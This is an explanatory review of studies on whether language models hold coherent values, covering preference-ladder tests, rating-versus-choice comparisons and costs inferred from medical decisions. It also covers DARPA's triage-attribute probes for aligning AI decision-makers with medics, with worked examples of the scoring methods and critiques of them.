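A respondent who prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar tested this in *Incoherent Values?* (2026) with 100 of Mazeika's outcomes. They wrote six variations of each, three better and three worse, to make a ladder of seven steps. A ladder about free speech, for instance, might run from a country that jails all its critics to one that protects them by law. They had the model choose between every step and 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each, and checked whether it chose each step at least as often as the one below.

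Averaged over 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the ladders passed this test against a given alternative, with scores ranging from 10.1% to 80.1%. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time, so confusion about the ladders doesn't explain the failures. Some models therefore preferred A to B and an improved A to A, but were less likely to choose the improved A over B than to choose A over B.

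The test is strict because one small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. If dips were independent and equally likely at all six transitions, a 59.5% pass rate would mean that about 8% of transitions had a dip. A step's position on the ladder helped predict choices that the researchers had held back, so the models were responding to the improvements.

A model can also pass the test by ignoring the improvements. If it always chooses the same side, its results form a flat line, which passes. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, but its average results were notably flat, and it showed a significant upward trend in only 58.0% of comparisons, the lowest share of any configuration. An untuned version of GLM-4.5 had the lowest pass rate but a significant trend in 87.4% of comparisons. Its scores came from its probabilities instead of its answers, which makes exact ties rarer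 and tiny dips easier to detect.

Mazeika and colleagues found that coherence increases with capability, but Ajayi and colleagues found no such pattern. GPT-5.4 mini did better than the full GPT-5.4, with and without reasoning. Turning on reasoning raised the pass rate by 17 to 33 percentage points for the three GPT-5.4 models, but it made little difference to Opus and Nemotron, and GLM-4.5's rate fell from 79.5% to 70.7%.

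The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Most of Mazeika's outcomes are very different from one another, so a model can rank them without contradiction even if its values are imprecise. Neighbouring steps on a ladder are much closer. Trhlik and colleagues found the same contrast within one study: rankings of all 50 outcomes barely changed between tasks, but when Qwen3 ranked only the outcomes about human life, the correlation between its rankings in the two most different conditions was 0.42. Ajayi's pass rates also varied by subject. Without reasoning, they averaged 68% for outcomes about life and species but only 38% for personal freedom.

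The current evidence therefore suggests that the broad order is stable but the fine distinctions are much less so. A triage adviser mostly needs the fine distinctions, because obvious choices, such as treating a dying patient before one with a sprained wrist, don't require advice.

### Ratings, choices and free answers to the same situations

Most of this evidence comes from forced choices alone. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) compared formats using the same 5,144 situations. It tested 35 configurations of open-weight models, which excludes most leading commercial models. Each model rated prepared responses one at a time, chose between pairs of them in both orders, and wrote its own answer without seeing the prepared ones. In a fourth test, it chose between its own earlier answer and the prepared ones.

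Ratings predicted choices. In the median configuration, the model chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, where 50% is chance and tied ratings count as half. The relationship was positive in all 17 configurations with enough usable data. Ten of these, all models trained to follow instructions, met all of the study's criteria for a dependable result.

The values behind the answers matched less well. The researchers scored the answers in each format for ten basic values, such as security, benevolence and power, and ranked the values for each model. The median correlations were 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free answers, and 0.43 between ratings and free answers. In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, picked a different response in all eight of its comparisons, and wrote about legal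 options and safety in its free answer.

The true agreement between a model's ratings and its free text may differ from 0.43 for two reasons. First, the researchers took only one answer per prompt, at temperature zero, so they couldn't tell how well a model's free text would agree with itself on a second attempt. Second, the scoring software was unreliable, and one scorer found no values in almost half of the free answers. The researchers concluded that none of the models had enough usable data to show that ratings and free text share a single value profile.

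Even the 0.73 may not reflect anything particular to each model. If most models put benevolence near the top and power near the bottom, one model's ratings will also correlate with another model's choices. A simple check would be to test whether a model's ratings predict its own choices better than they predict other models' choices. If they don't, the profile describes language models in general.

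The fourth test gave the strongest result: all 17 eligible configurations preferred their own earlier answers to the prepared ones. The median score was 0.79 on a scale from −1 (always the prepared answer) to 1 (always the model's own), even though choices that changed with the order of the options counted as 0. The models may have written better answers than the prepared ones, in which case other models would prefer them too. Either way, a forced choice between prepared responses usually left out the one the model would have picked.

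### Costs inferred from medical decisions

If a model's choices imply one set of values and its own account gives another, a researcher can test which better predicts its decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, did this for medical diagnosis in a collaboration between Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research. They gave four model configurations cases involving heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever or infant crying. The method has four steps:

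1. The model estimates the probability p that the patient has the illness.
2. In a separate prompt, it diagnoses the illness, rules it out or defers the decision.
3. The researchers fit a random utility model to find the costs that best explain these decisions.
4. They ask the model what costs it would use, and compare the two sets.

Suppose the losses inferred for a model are 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring. If p is the probability of illness, diagnosing it has an expected loss of 1 − p, and ruling it out has an expected loss of 4p. To keep the expected loss lowest, the model should rule the illness out when p is below 12.5%, diagnose it when p is above 50%, and defer in between. If the model's stated loss for a missed illness is 10 instead, it should rule the illness out only when p is below 5%. For a patient with a 10% chance of illness, the model should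 rule the illness out under the inferred losses but defer under the stated ones, so this case can test which set better predicts its choices.

The table shows how often each set of costs predicted the model's decision. For the last column, the researchers put the model's probability estimate in the prompt and inferred the costs again from the new decisions.

| Model | Stated costs | Inferred costs | Inferred costs, probability in prompt |
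|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The comparison favors the inferred costs, because the researchers seem to have scored them on the same decisions they used to fit them. Some models also deferred almost every time in some settings, and predicting that a model will always defer would match those decisions well without showing much about how it weighs errors. It would be fairer to fit the costs to half of the cases and test them on the other half.

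The last column is the most informative about stability. The probability added to the prompt was the model's own estimate and contained no information about costs, so a model with fixed beliefs and fixed costs should have made the same decisions as before. Instead, the models deferred less, and the inferred cost of deferring rose. Random error in the probability estimates doesn't seem to be the reason, because adding noise that shifted them by about 10% changed the median cost ratios by at most 2.5%. The models may not have fully used their estimates until the prompt stated them. If so, the costs inferred from the original decisions partly measured how the models handled uncertainty. A hospital could then change a model's apparent priorities by displaying a risk score next to each case.

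## Measuring triage attributes with probes: a worked case

DARPA has spent several years testing whether short triage dilemmas can measure a medic's attributes well enough to make useful predictions. Its In the Moment programme, which funded the ambulance dilemma, gives similar dilemmas to people and AI systems and measures how alike their answers are. It then checks whether people trust the systems that resemble them. The programme focuses on difficult decisions, which DARPA (2023) describes as those where trusted decision-makers disagree and no correct answer exists.

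A typical study has five steps:

1. A medic answers triage probes, and researchers turn the answers into a profile for each attribute.
2. Engineers set AI systems to match different profiles, some close to the medic's and some far from it.
3. The systems answer triage probes.
4. The medic reads each system's decisions without knowing who made them, rates how trustworthy the decision-maker seems, and says whether they would delegate to it.
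5. The researchers test whether medics give higher ratings to the systems that resemble them.

The original plan (DARPA, 2022) also included decisions by a human professional and by a *baseline* system that had no information about the attributes.

Hu and colleagues carried out the second step by describing an attribute in the prompt and sampling ten answers, five with an instruction to show the attribute strongly and five with the opposite instruction. To get a decision high in fairness, they counted the first five answers as votes for the options chosen and the other five as votes against. With this method, the share of Llama 2 13B's picks that matched the intended label rose from about half to 83% for high targets and 86% for low ones. So engineers can steer a model between labelled options, but the labels may not describe how any real medic decides.

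If the fifth step finds a link, the probes must have picked up something about the medics. A null result is harder to interpret because the probes, the systems or the hypothesis could be at fault, and this was a problem for some of the programme's early results.

### Isolating one attribute

A probe isolates an attribute if its options differ on that attribute, are otherwise equally preferable, and are all medically acceptable. If any trained medic would reject one of the options, the probe measures training instead. DARPA accordingly defines a key decision-making attribute as something other than competence and expertise that shapes an expert's decisions.

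The ambulance dilemma has no medically wrong option, but it confounds continuing care with moral desert. Changing the details separates them:

| Version | First patient | Second patient | Attribute that separates the options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Robber, already loaded | Clerk, still inside | Continuing care and moral desert, in opposite directions |
| Equal blame | Bystander, already loaded | Bystander, still inside | Continuing care |
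| Equal progress | Robber, on the pavement | Clerk, on the pavement | Moral desert |

A medic who stays with the bystander but leaves the robber probably cares about both continuing care and what patients deserve. A researcher who used only the original dilemma would score this medic low on continuing care.

Whoever wrote each of Hu and colleagues' scenarios also labelled its options, and at least one other researcher reviewed the labels. The researchers designed the labels to be obvious to anyone who knew the attribute's definition. That makes scoring easy, but it may also help respondents guess what a probe measures. Even when researchers agree on an option's label, respondents may choose that option for a reason other than the one the label names.

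*Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate probe, in which a combat medic sees two casualties and must pick one of five courses of action. It is one of ten probes for *volume of life*, the priority someone gives to saving as many people as possible. Medics score high if they favour the casualty who is more likely to survive and low if they favour the one in more critical condition.

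Their other main attribute is *quality of life*, a preference for patients who are expected to function well after treatment. It is hard to separate from volume of life because patients with milder injuries are often more likely both to survive and to recover fully. A probe that isolates volume of life needs two casualties with different chances of survival but the same prospects if they survive, while a probe for quality of life needs two with the same chance of survival but different prospects afterward.

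Training can also distort the scores. A medic who has learned to treat the most urgent patient first may do so out of habit and get a low volume-of-life score. Including some dilemmas where the usual protocol favours the more survivable casualty would help distinguish habit from a lasting priority.

### From answers to a distribution

Suppose each course of action has a score between 0 and 1 for volume of life. The simplest profile of a medic is the average score of their choices. Cohn and colleagues use the whole distribution instead, because an average of 0.5 could come from a medic who always compromises or from one who alternates between extremes.

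A medic who answers a dozen probes leaves only a dozen points on the scale. *Kernel density estimation* turns them into a smooth curve by placing a small bell curve over each point and averaging the curves:

f(x) = [K((x − x₁)/h) + … + K((x − xₙ)/h)] / (n·h)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the medic's scores, K is the bell curve, and h is the *bandwidth*, which sets the width of each bell.

The researchers then compare the medic's curve with the AI system's by *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. It is easiest to calculate when the scale has only a few ranges, such as low, middle and high. If pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of the medic's and the system's answers in range i, and mᵢ is the average of the two, then

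divergence = ½ Σ pᵢ·log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ·log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

For smooth curves, an integral replaces the sum. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap, so subtracting it from 1 gives an alignment score.

| | Low | Middle | High | Alignment with Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 10% | 20% | 70% | |
| System A | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.97 |
| System B | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.63 |

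For System B, the averages are 40%, 20% and 40%. Ruth's sum is 0.1·log₂(0.1/0.4) + 0.2·log₂(0.2/0.2) + 0.7·log₂(0.7/0.4), or about 0.37. System B's sum is the same by symmetry, so the divergence is 0.37 and the alignment is 0.63. So a system with roughly the opposite priorities to Ruth's can score well above 0.

The bandwidth can affect alignment more than the answers do. Suppose all of Ruth's scores are 0.4 and all of Tom's are 0.6. With a bandwidth of 0.05, their curves barely overlap and their alignment is about 0.09. Raising the bandwidth to 0.20 raises the alignment to about 0.84. Cohn and colleagues estimated that accurate profiles need 30 to 50 probes per person per scenario, and they adopted kernel density estimation partly because they had fewer. But smoothing fills the gaps between answers without adding information about the medic.

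Comparing distributions also ignores which answer went with which probe. Suppose Ruth favours the more survivable casualty in the first three of six probes and the more critical one in the last three, while an AI system does the opposite. They disagree on every dilemma, but their distributions are identical, so their alignment is a perfect 1. This may not matter if the order of the probes is arbitrary and the differences between them are noise, but it does if Ruth was responding to something about the patients, because the system did not respond to it as she did.

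Cohn and colleagues expect some of this variation. They suggest that a medic who gives high priority to volume of life might start with the casualties most likely to survive, then move to more critical ones after saving enough people. In their view, the behaviour changes while the attribute stays the same. That is plausible, but if a researcher can after the fact attribute any change to circumstances, no pattern of answers would count against a stable attribute. Researchers could test the idea more firmly by predicting when the medic will switch.

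### Five results from the same team

Cohn and colleagues report a sequence of studies over about a year, in which they revised the probes and the scoring as they went:

| Stage | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First study | 10 people, 28 probe responses in total | Answers formed clusters |
| Internal test | Three other attributes | Single-number targets gave alignment scores mostly between 0.3 and 0.5 |
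| Dry run | 32 people, about 12 probes per attribute | Alignment did not significantly predict trust |
| Six-probe study | Six probes per scenario | Alignment predicted trust for volume of life but not quality of life |
| Rescoring | Same data as the six-probe study | Alignment predicted trust for both |

The first study included medical professionals and lay people. Experts scored the answers for quality of life, priority given to the mission, and willingness to deny or withdraw care. The researchers took the clusters in their plot as a sign of distinct decision-making styles, but each point was one answer rather than one person. Ten people averaged fewer than three answers each, which is too few to separate a person's style from the effect of the particular dilemmas.

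The internal test compared single-number targets with full distributions. Even AI systems that the team had designed to match the target perfectly scored low against the single numbers, likely because a single number can't represent variation. Suppose 30% of Tom's answers are low, 40% are in the middle and 30% are high. A system that copied this pattern exactly would have an alignment of 1 with his distribution. If the target were only his average, with all the probability in the middle range, the same system would score about 0.60. The team may have calculated the single-number scores differently, but any method that penalises variation would have a similar problem.

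Cohn and colleagues adopted distributions because they spread the alignment scores out more. A wider spread makes a correlation with trust easier to detect if the scores are accurate. But scores can also spread out because they are noisy, so a wide spread isn't evidence of accuracy.

The dry run was the first proper test of whether alignment predicts trust. Military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and civilian paramedics answered both text and virtual-reality scenarios. The researchers found no significant link between alignment and trust, which they attributed partly to having too few probes and partly to dilemmas that left participants unsure how to apply their usual strategies. They also thought the AI systems needed training on a wider range of situations.

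The sample was also small. If the true correlation were 0.22, about what later studies found, a study of 32 people giving one rating each would have about a 22% chance of producing a significant result. Participants rated several decision-makers, which would raise that chance, but the null result is still weak evidence against the hypothesis.

For the six-probe study, the team changed many things at once. They shortened the scenarios, showed participants the options each system had rejected, revised how they estimated distributions, and added a standard trauma score summarising how badly each patient is hurt. For volume of life, alignment now predicted both trust and willingness to delegate. This relationship was reportedly stronger than before, but the text doesn't include its strength or the number of participants.

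The trauma score may explain why only one attribute worked. It bears directly on a patient's chance of survival, which is the main consideration in a volume-of-life dilemma, but it is a much weaker guide to how well the patient will function afterwards. It could therefore have made volume-of-life dilemmas clearer without helping with those about later functioning. Using fewer probes probably didn't help in itself, since six probes that correlate at 0.10 have a combined reliability of only 0.40 by the Spearman–Brown formula.

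### Scoring against a calibration population

After the quality-of-life attribute performed poorly, Cohn and colleagues changed how they scored the answers. Experts had previously assigned a fixed score to each option. The new method used a *calibration population*, a larger group who answered both simple trade-off questions and the realistic triage probes. The researchers used the simple questions to estimate where each person stood on the attribute, and the triage probes to see what people at each level tended to choose. They could then infer a new participant's level from their pattern of choices.

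Suppose that half of medics are high on volume of life and half are low, and that the calibration population chose the more survivable casualty at these rates:

| | High on the attribute | Low on the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| First probe | 80% | 40% |
| Second probe | 60% | 50% |

Ruth picks the more survivable casualty only in the first probe, and Tom does so only in the second. Fixed scoring gives each of them one point out of two. But Ruth's answers are 0.8/0.4 × 0.4/0.5 = 1.6 times as likely from someone high on the attribute as from someone low on it, so she has a 62% chance of being high. Tom's are 0.2/0.6 × 0.6/0.5 = 0.4 times as likely, so he has a 29% chance. Calibration gives more weight to the first probe because it separates the two groups better. Thurstonian scoring uses differences between statements in a similar way.

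When the team rescored the six-probe study with this method, alignment predicted trust and delegation for both attributes. The rescoring was *post hoc*, meaning the team did it after seeing the original results. Trying several reasonable scoring methods gives researchers more chances to find the result they expect, even if none of the methods is more accurate. The method has a sound rationale, but it needs to be tested in a new study with the scoring rules fixed beforehand. The text again includes no effect sizes, so it is unclear how much the new scoring improved the prediction.

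The team also intended to use the same calibration for AI systems. This assumes that a choice means the same thing when an AI system makes it as when a person does. If a language model picks the more survivable casualty because that option is listed first, the team would score the pick as concern for saving lives, because the calibration is based on people.

### Shared attributes or simple agreement

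People may trust a decision-maker for making the choices they would have made, whether or not they share a lasting attribute with that decision-maker. A study from the same programme, with several of the same researchers, suggests that agreement alone has some effect on trust. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, recruited 263 civilians with no medical training. Each participant made four triage decisions, then saw a fictional decision-maker face very similar dilemmas and make either the same choice or the opposite one.

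Alignment was scored as 1 for the same choice and 0 for the opposite choice, without using a profile or distribution. It correlated with trust at 0.22 among people recruited through Amazon's crowdworking site and 0.15 among those recruited on Reddit. In a model that accounted for repeated answers, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high when the choices matched, at least for participants who had to press a button to see an explanation of the decision.

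The programme's later results with attribute profiles are about the same size. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, tested 64 military medical personnel, mostly combat medics. They measured four attributes:

- merit focus, or how much a patient's responsibility for the situation matters;
- affiliation focus, or how much it matters whether the patient belongs to the medic's own unit;
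- personal safety, or how much medics protect themselves when there is danger;
- search or stay, or whether they look for more casualties or keep treating the ones they have.

Each participant answered probes and then rated decisions by AI systems that were aligned with their profile, misaligned with it or left at baseline. The correlation between alignment and trust was 0.22 when the systems matched participants on one attribute and 0.23 when they matched on several. Both correlations were statistically significant, but each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in trust ratings.

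When participants had to choose between an aligned system and the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time, which met the programme's goal. The second phase aimed to raise this preference from 60% to 85%, according to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* by Kitware, which employs several of Hu's team.

The 85% and the correlation of 0.23 are compatible, because a medic who always trusts the aligned system slightly more will choose it every time. Differences in how generously medics rate everyone also affect the correlation, but not a choice between two systems. The 95% margin of error on the 85% is about 4 percentage points if the figure comes from 256 independent choices, the number of observations in the accompanying analysis. It is closer to 9 if each medic made four choices and always chose the same way.

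A comparison with the baseline also can't show that medics like the aligned system *because* it matches them. Perhaps most medics would treat a victim before an attacker. A system that does the same would be aligned with most of them, and they would probably trust it more than a system with no clear policy, even if the probes couldn't distinguish one medic from another. A stronger test is whether Ruth prefers the system aligned with her to the one aligned with Tom, and Tom prefers the one aligned with him. The misaligned systems in this study are a step towards such a test, but McVay and colleagues report the forced choice only for the aligned system against the baseline.

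For DARPA's practical purpose, a profile might only need to predict which decisions a medic will agree with. It should still predict them better than a simple count of how often the medic and the system made the same choice in earlier dilemmas. Smith and colleagues' results can't show conclusively whether profiles do this, because the participants were civilians and the dilemmas came in near-identical pairs. But the correlations were similar, so there is no sign so far that profiles predict better.

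People may also trust a system that has poor judgement. Cohn and colleagues warn that a personalised system could amplify its user's biases, for example by giving patients with severe disabilities a lower priority because the user weights quality of life heavily. The user might trust the system because it shares this bias. When there is no correct decision, higher trust shows that people find the system's decisions acceptable, not that patients are better off.

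### Whether probe scores predict freer behaviour

Trust ratings test the probes only indirectly. A more direct test is whether a medic's answers on a desktop computer predict what that medic does without a list of options. McVay and colleagues ran this test in an open virtual-reality world, where triage was more realistic.

They report that the probe scores predicted the order in which medics treated patients, whom they evacuated, and how they tagged casualties, and they list effects involving proximity and a threat introduced into the scenario. They don't give the size of any of these effects. A correlation of 0.15 would make the probes nearly useless for predicting what an individual medic will do, while 0.60 would be strong by the standards of personality research.

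The number of relationships tested also matters. Four attributes and five kinds of behaviour make 20 combinations, and on average one of these would be significant at the 5% level by chance. A full table of correlations, including the weak ones, would show whether each attribute predicts the behaviour it should. For example, search or stay should predict how soon medics leave a patient to look for others, but not whether they treat members of their own unit first.

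The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran a similar trial with DARPA's methods in October 2025. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, participants answered desktop scenarios, entered virtual reality, and then decided whether to delegate to an unseen "medic" whose priorities were aligned or misaligned with theirs. They learned only after the exercise that the medic was an AI. Dstl announced the trial in March 2026 without giving results.

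Neither the desktop nor the virtual-reality results show whether a person's attributes stay the same over time. Cohn and colleagues define the attributes as stable but list changes in people's profiles over time as a topic for future research. Retesting some of the medics a few months later would provide better evidence.

### The cost of asking more

Asking the 30 to 50 probes that Cohn and colleagues wanted could make the profiles more reliable, but long runs of similar questions can also change how people answer. In *The More You Ask, the Less You Get*, Li, Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues (2022) argue that respondents reveal more with each extra question but also learn shortcuts that work only for that kind of question. Their answers become more predictable, but may reflect the shortcuts more than what they would do elsewhere.

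In one experiment, 300 people made 32 choices between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger sum later. Each amount and delay was hidden in a box until the person moved the mouse over it. People opened boxes 8.9 times on average for the first choice but 4.9 times for the last. They also increasingly took a shortcut, moving between the two amounts or the two delays instead of weighing up each offer as a whole. When delays appeared in hours rather than days, people increasingly compared the delays and were less willing to wait.

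Li and colleagues then checked how many questions gave the best predictions:

| Questions | Outcome to predict | Best point |
|---|---|---|
| 20 choices about money now or later | Answers to a different set of such choices | Peak after 7 to 9 questions |
| Same | Self-reported behaviour, such as smoking and flossing | No clear gain after 6 |
| Same | Credit scores | No clear gain after 7 |
| 20 choices between four computers | A choice between six computers | Peak after 3 to 6 questions |

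So extra questions made predictions worse for other choice tasks, but for behaviour outside the study they only stopped helping. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method may have contributed to the fall in the first row, since it selected each new question to be harder for that person. The computer study, which had only 70 participants, used the same fixed questions for everyone and still found an early peak. Eye tracking showed that participants looked at 77% of the information for the first question and 61% for the last.

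Nobody has shown that triage probes have the same problem, but they are repetitive enough for it to be a concern. After ten dilemmas about volume of life, a medic might stop reading about the patients and choose the one with the better trauma score. The answers would become very consistent, which would make the profile look more reliable.

As a rough calculation, suppose the true correlation between volume of life and conduct in virtual reality is 0.50, and single probes correlate with one another at 0.10. If the conduct scores contain no error, twelve probes would give an observed correlation of about 0.38 and forty would give 0.45. But if the shortcut lowers the true correlation to 0.40, forty probes would give only 0.36, slightly less than the 0.38 from twelve probes without it.

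Spreading the probes over several days might limit this. Mixing dilemmas about different attributes would make it harder to settle on one rule. The researchers could also compare profiles from the first ten probes and the last ten to see which better predicts behaviour in virtual reality. This is less of a problem with AI systems, because each probe can go into a new conversation, with no earlier questions for the system to adapt to. Fifty probes in a row could therefore distort the medic's profile even if they accurately profile the system that is supposed to match the medic.
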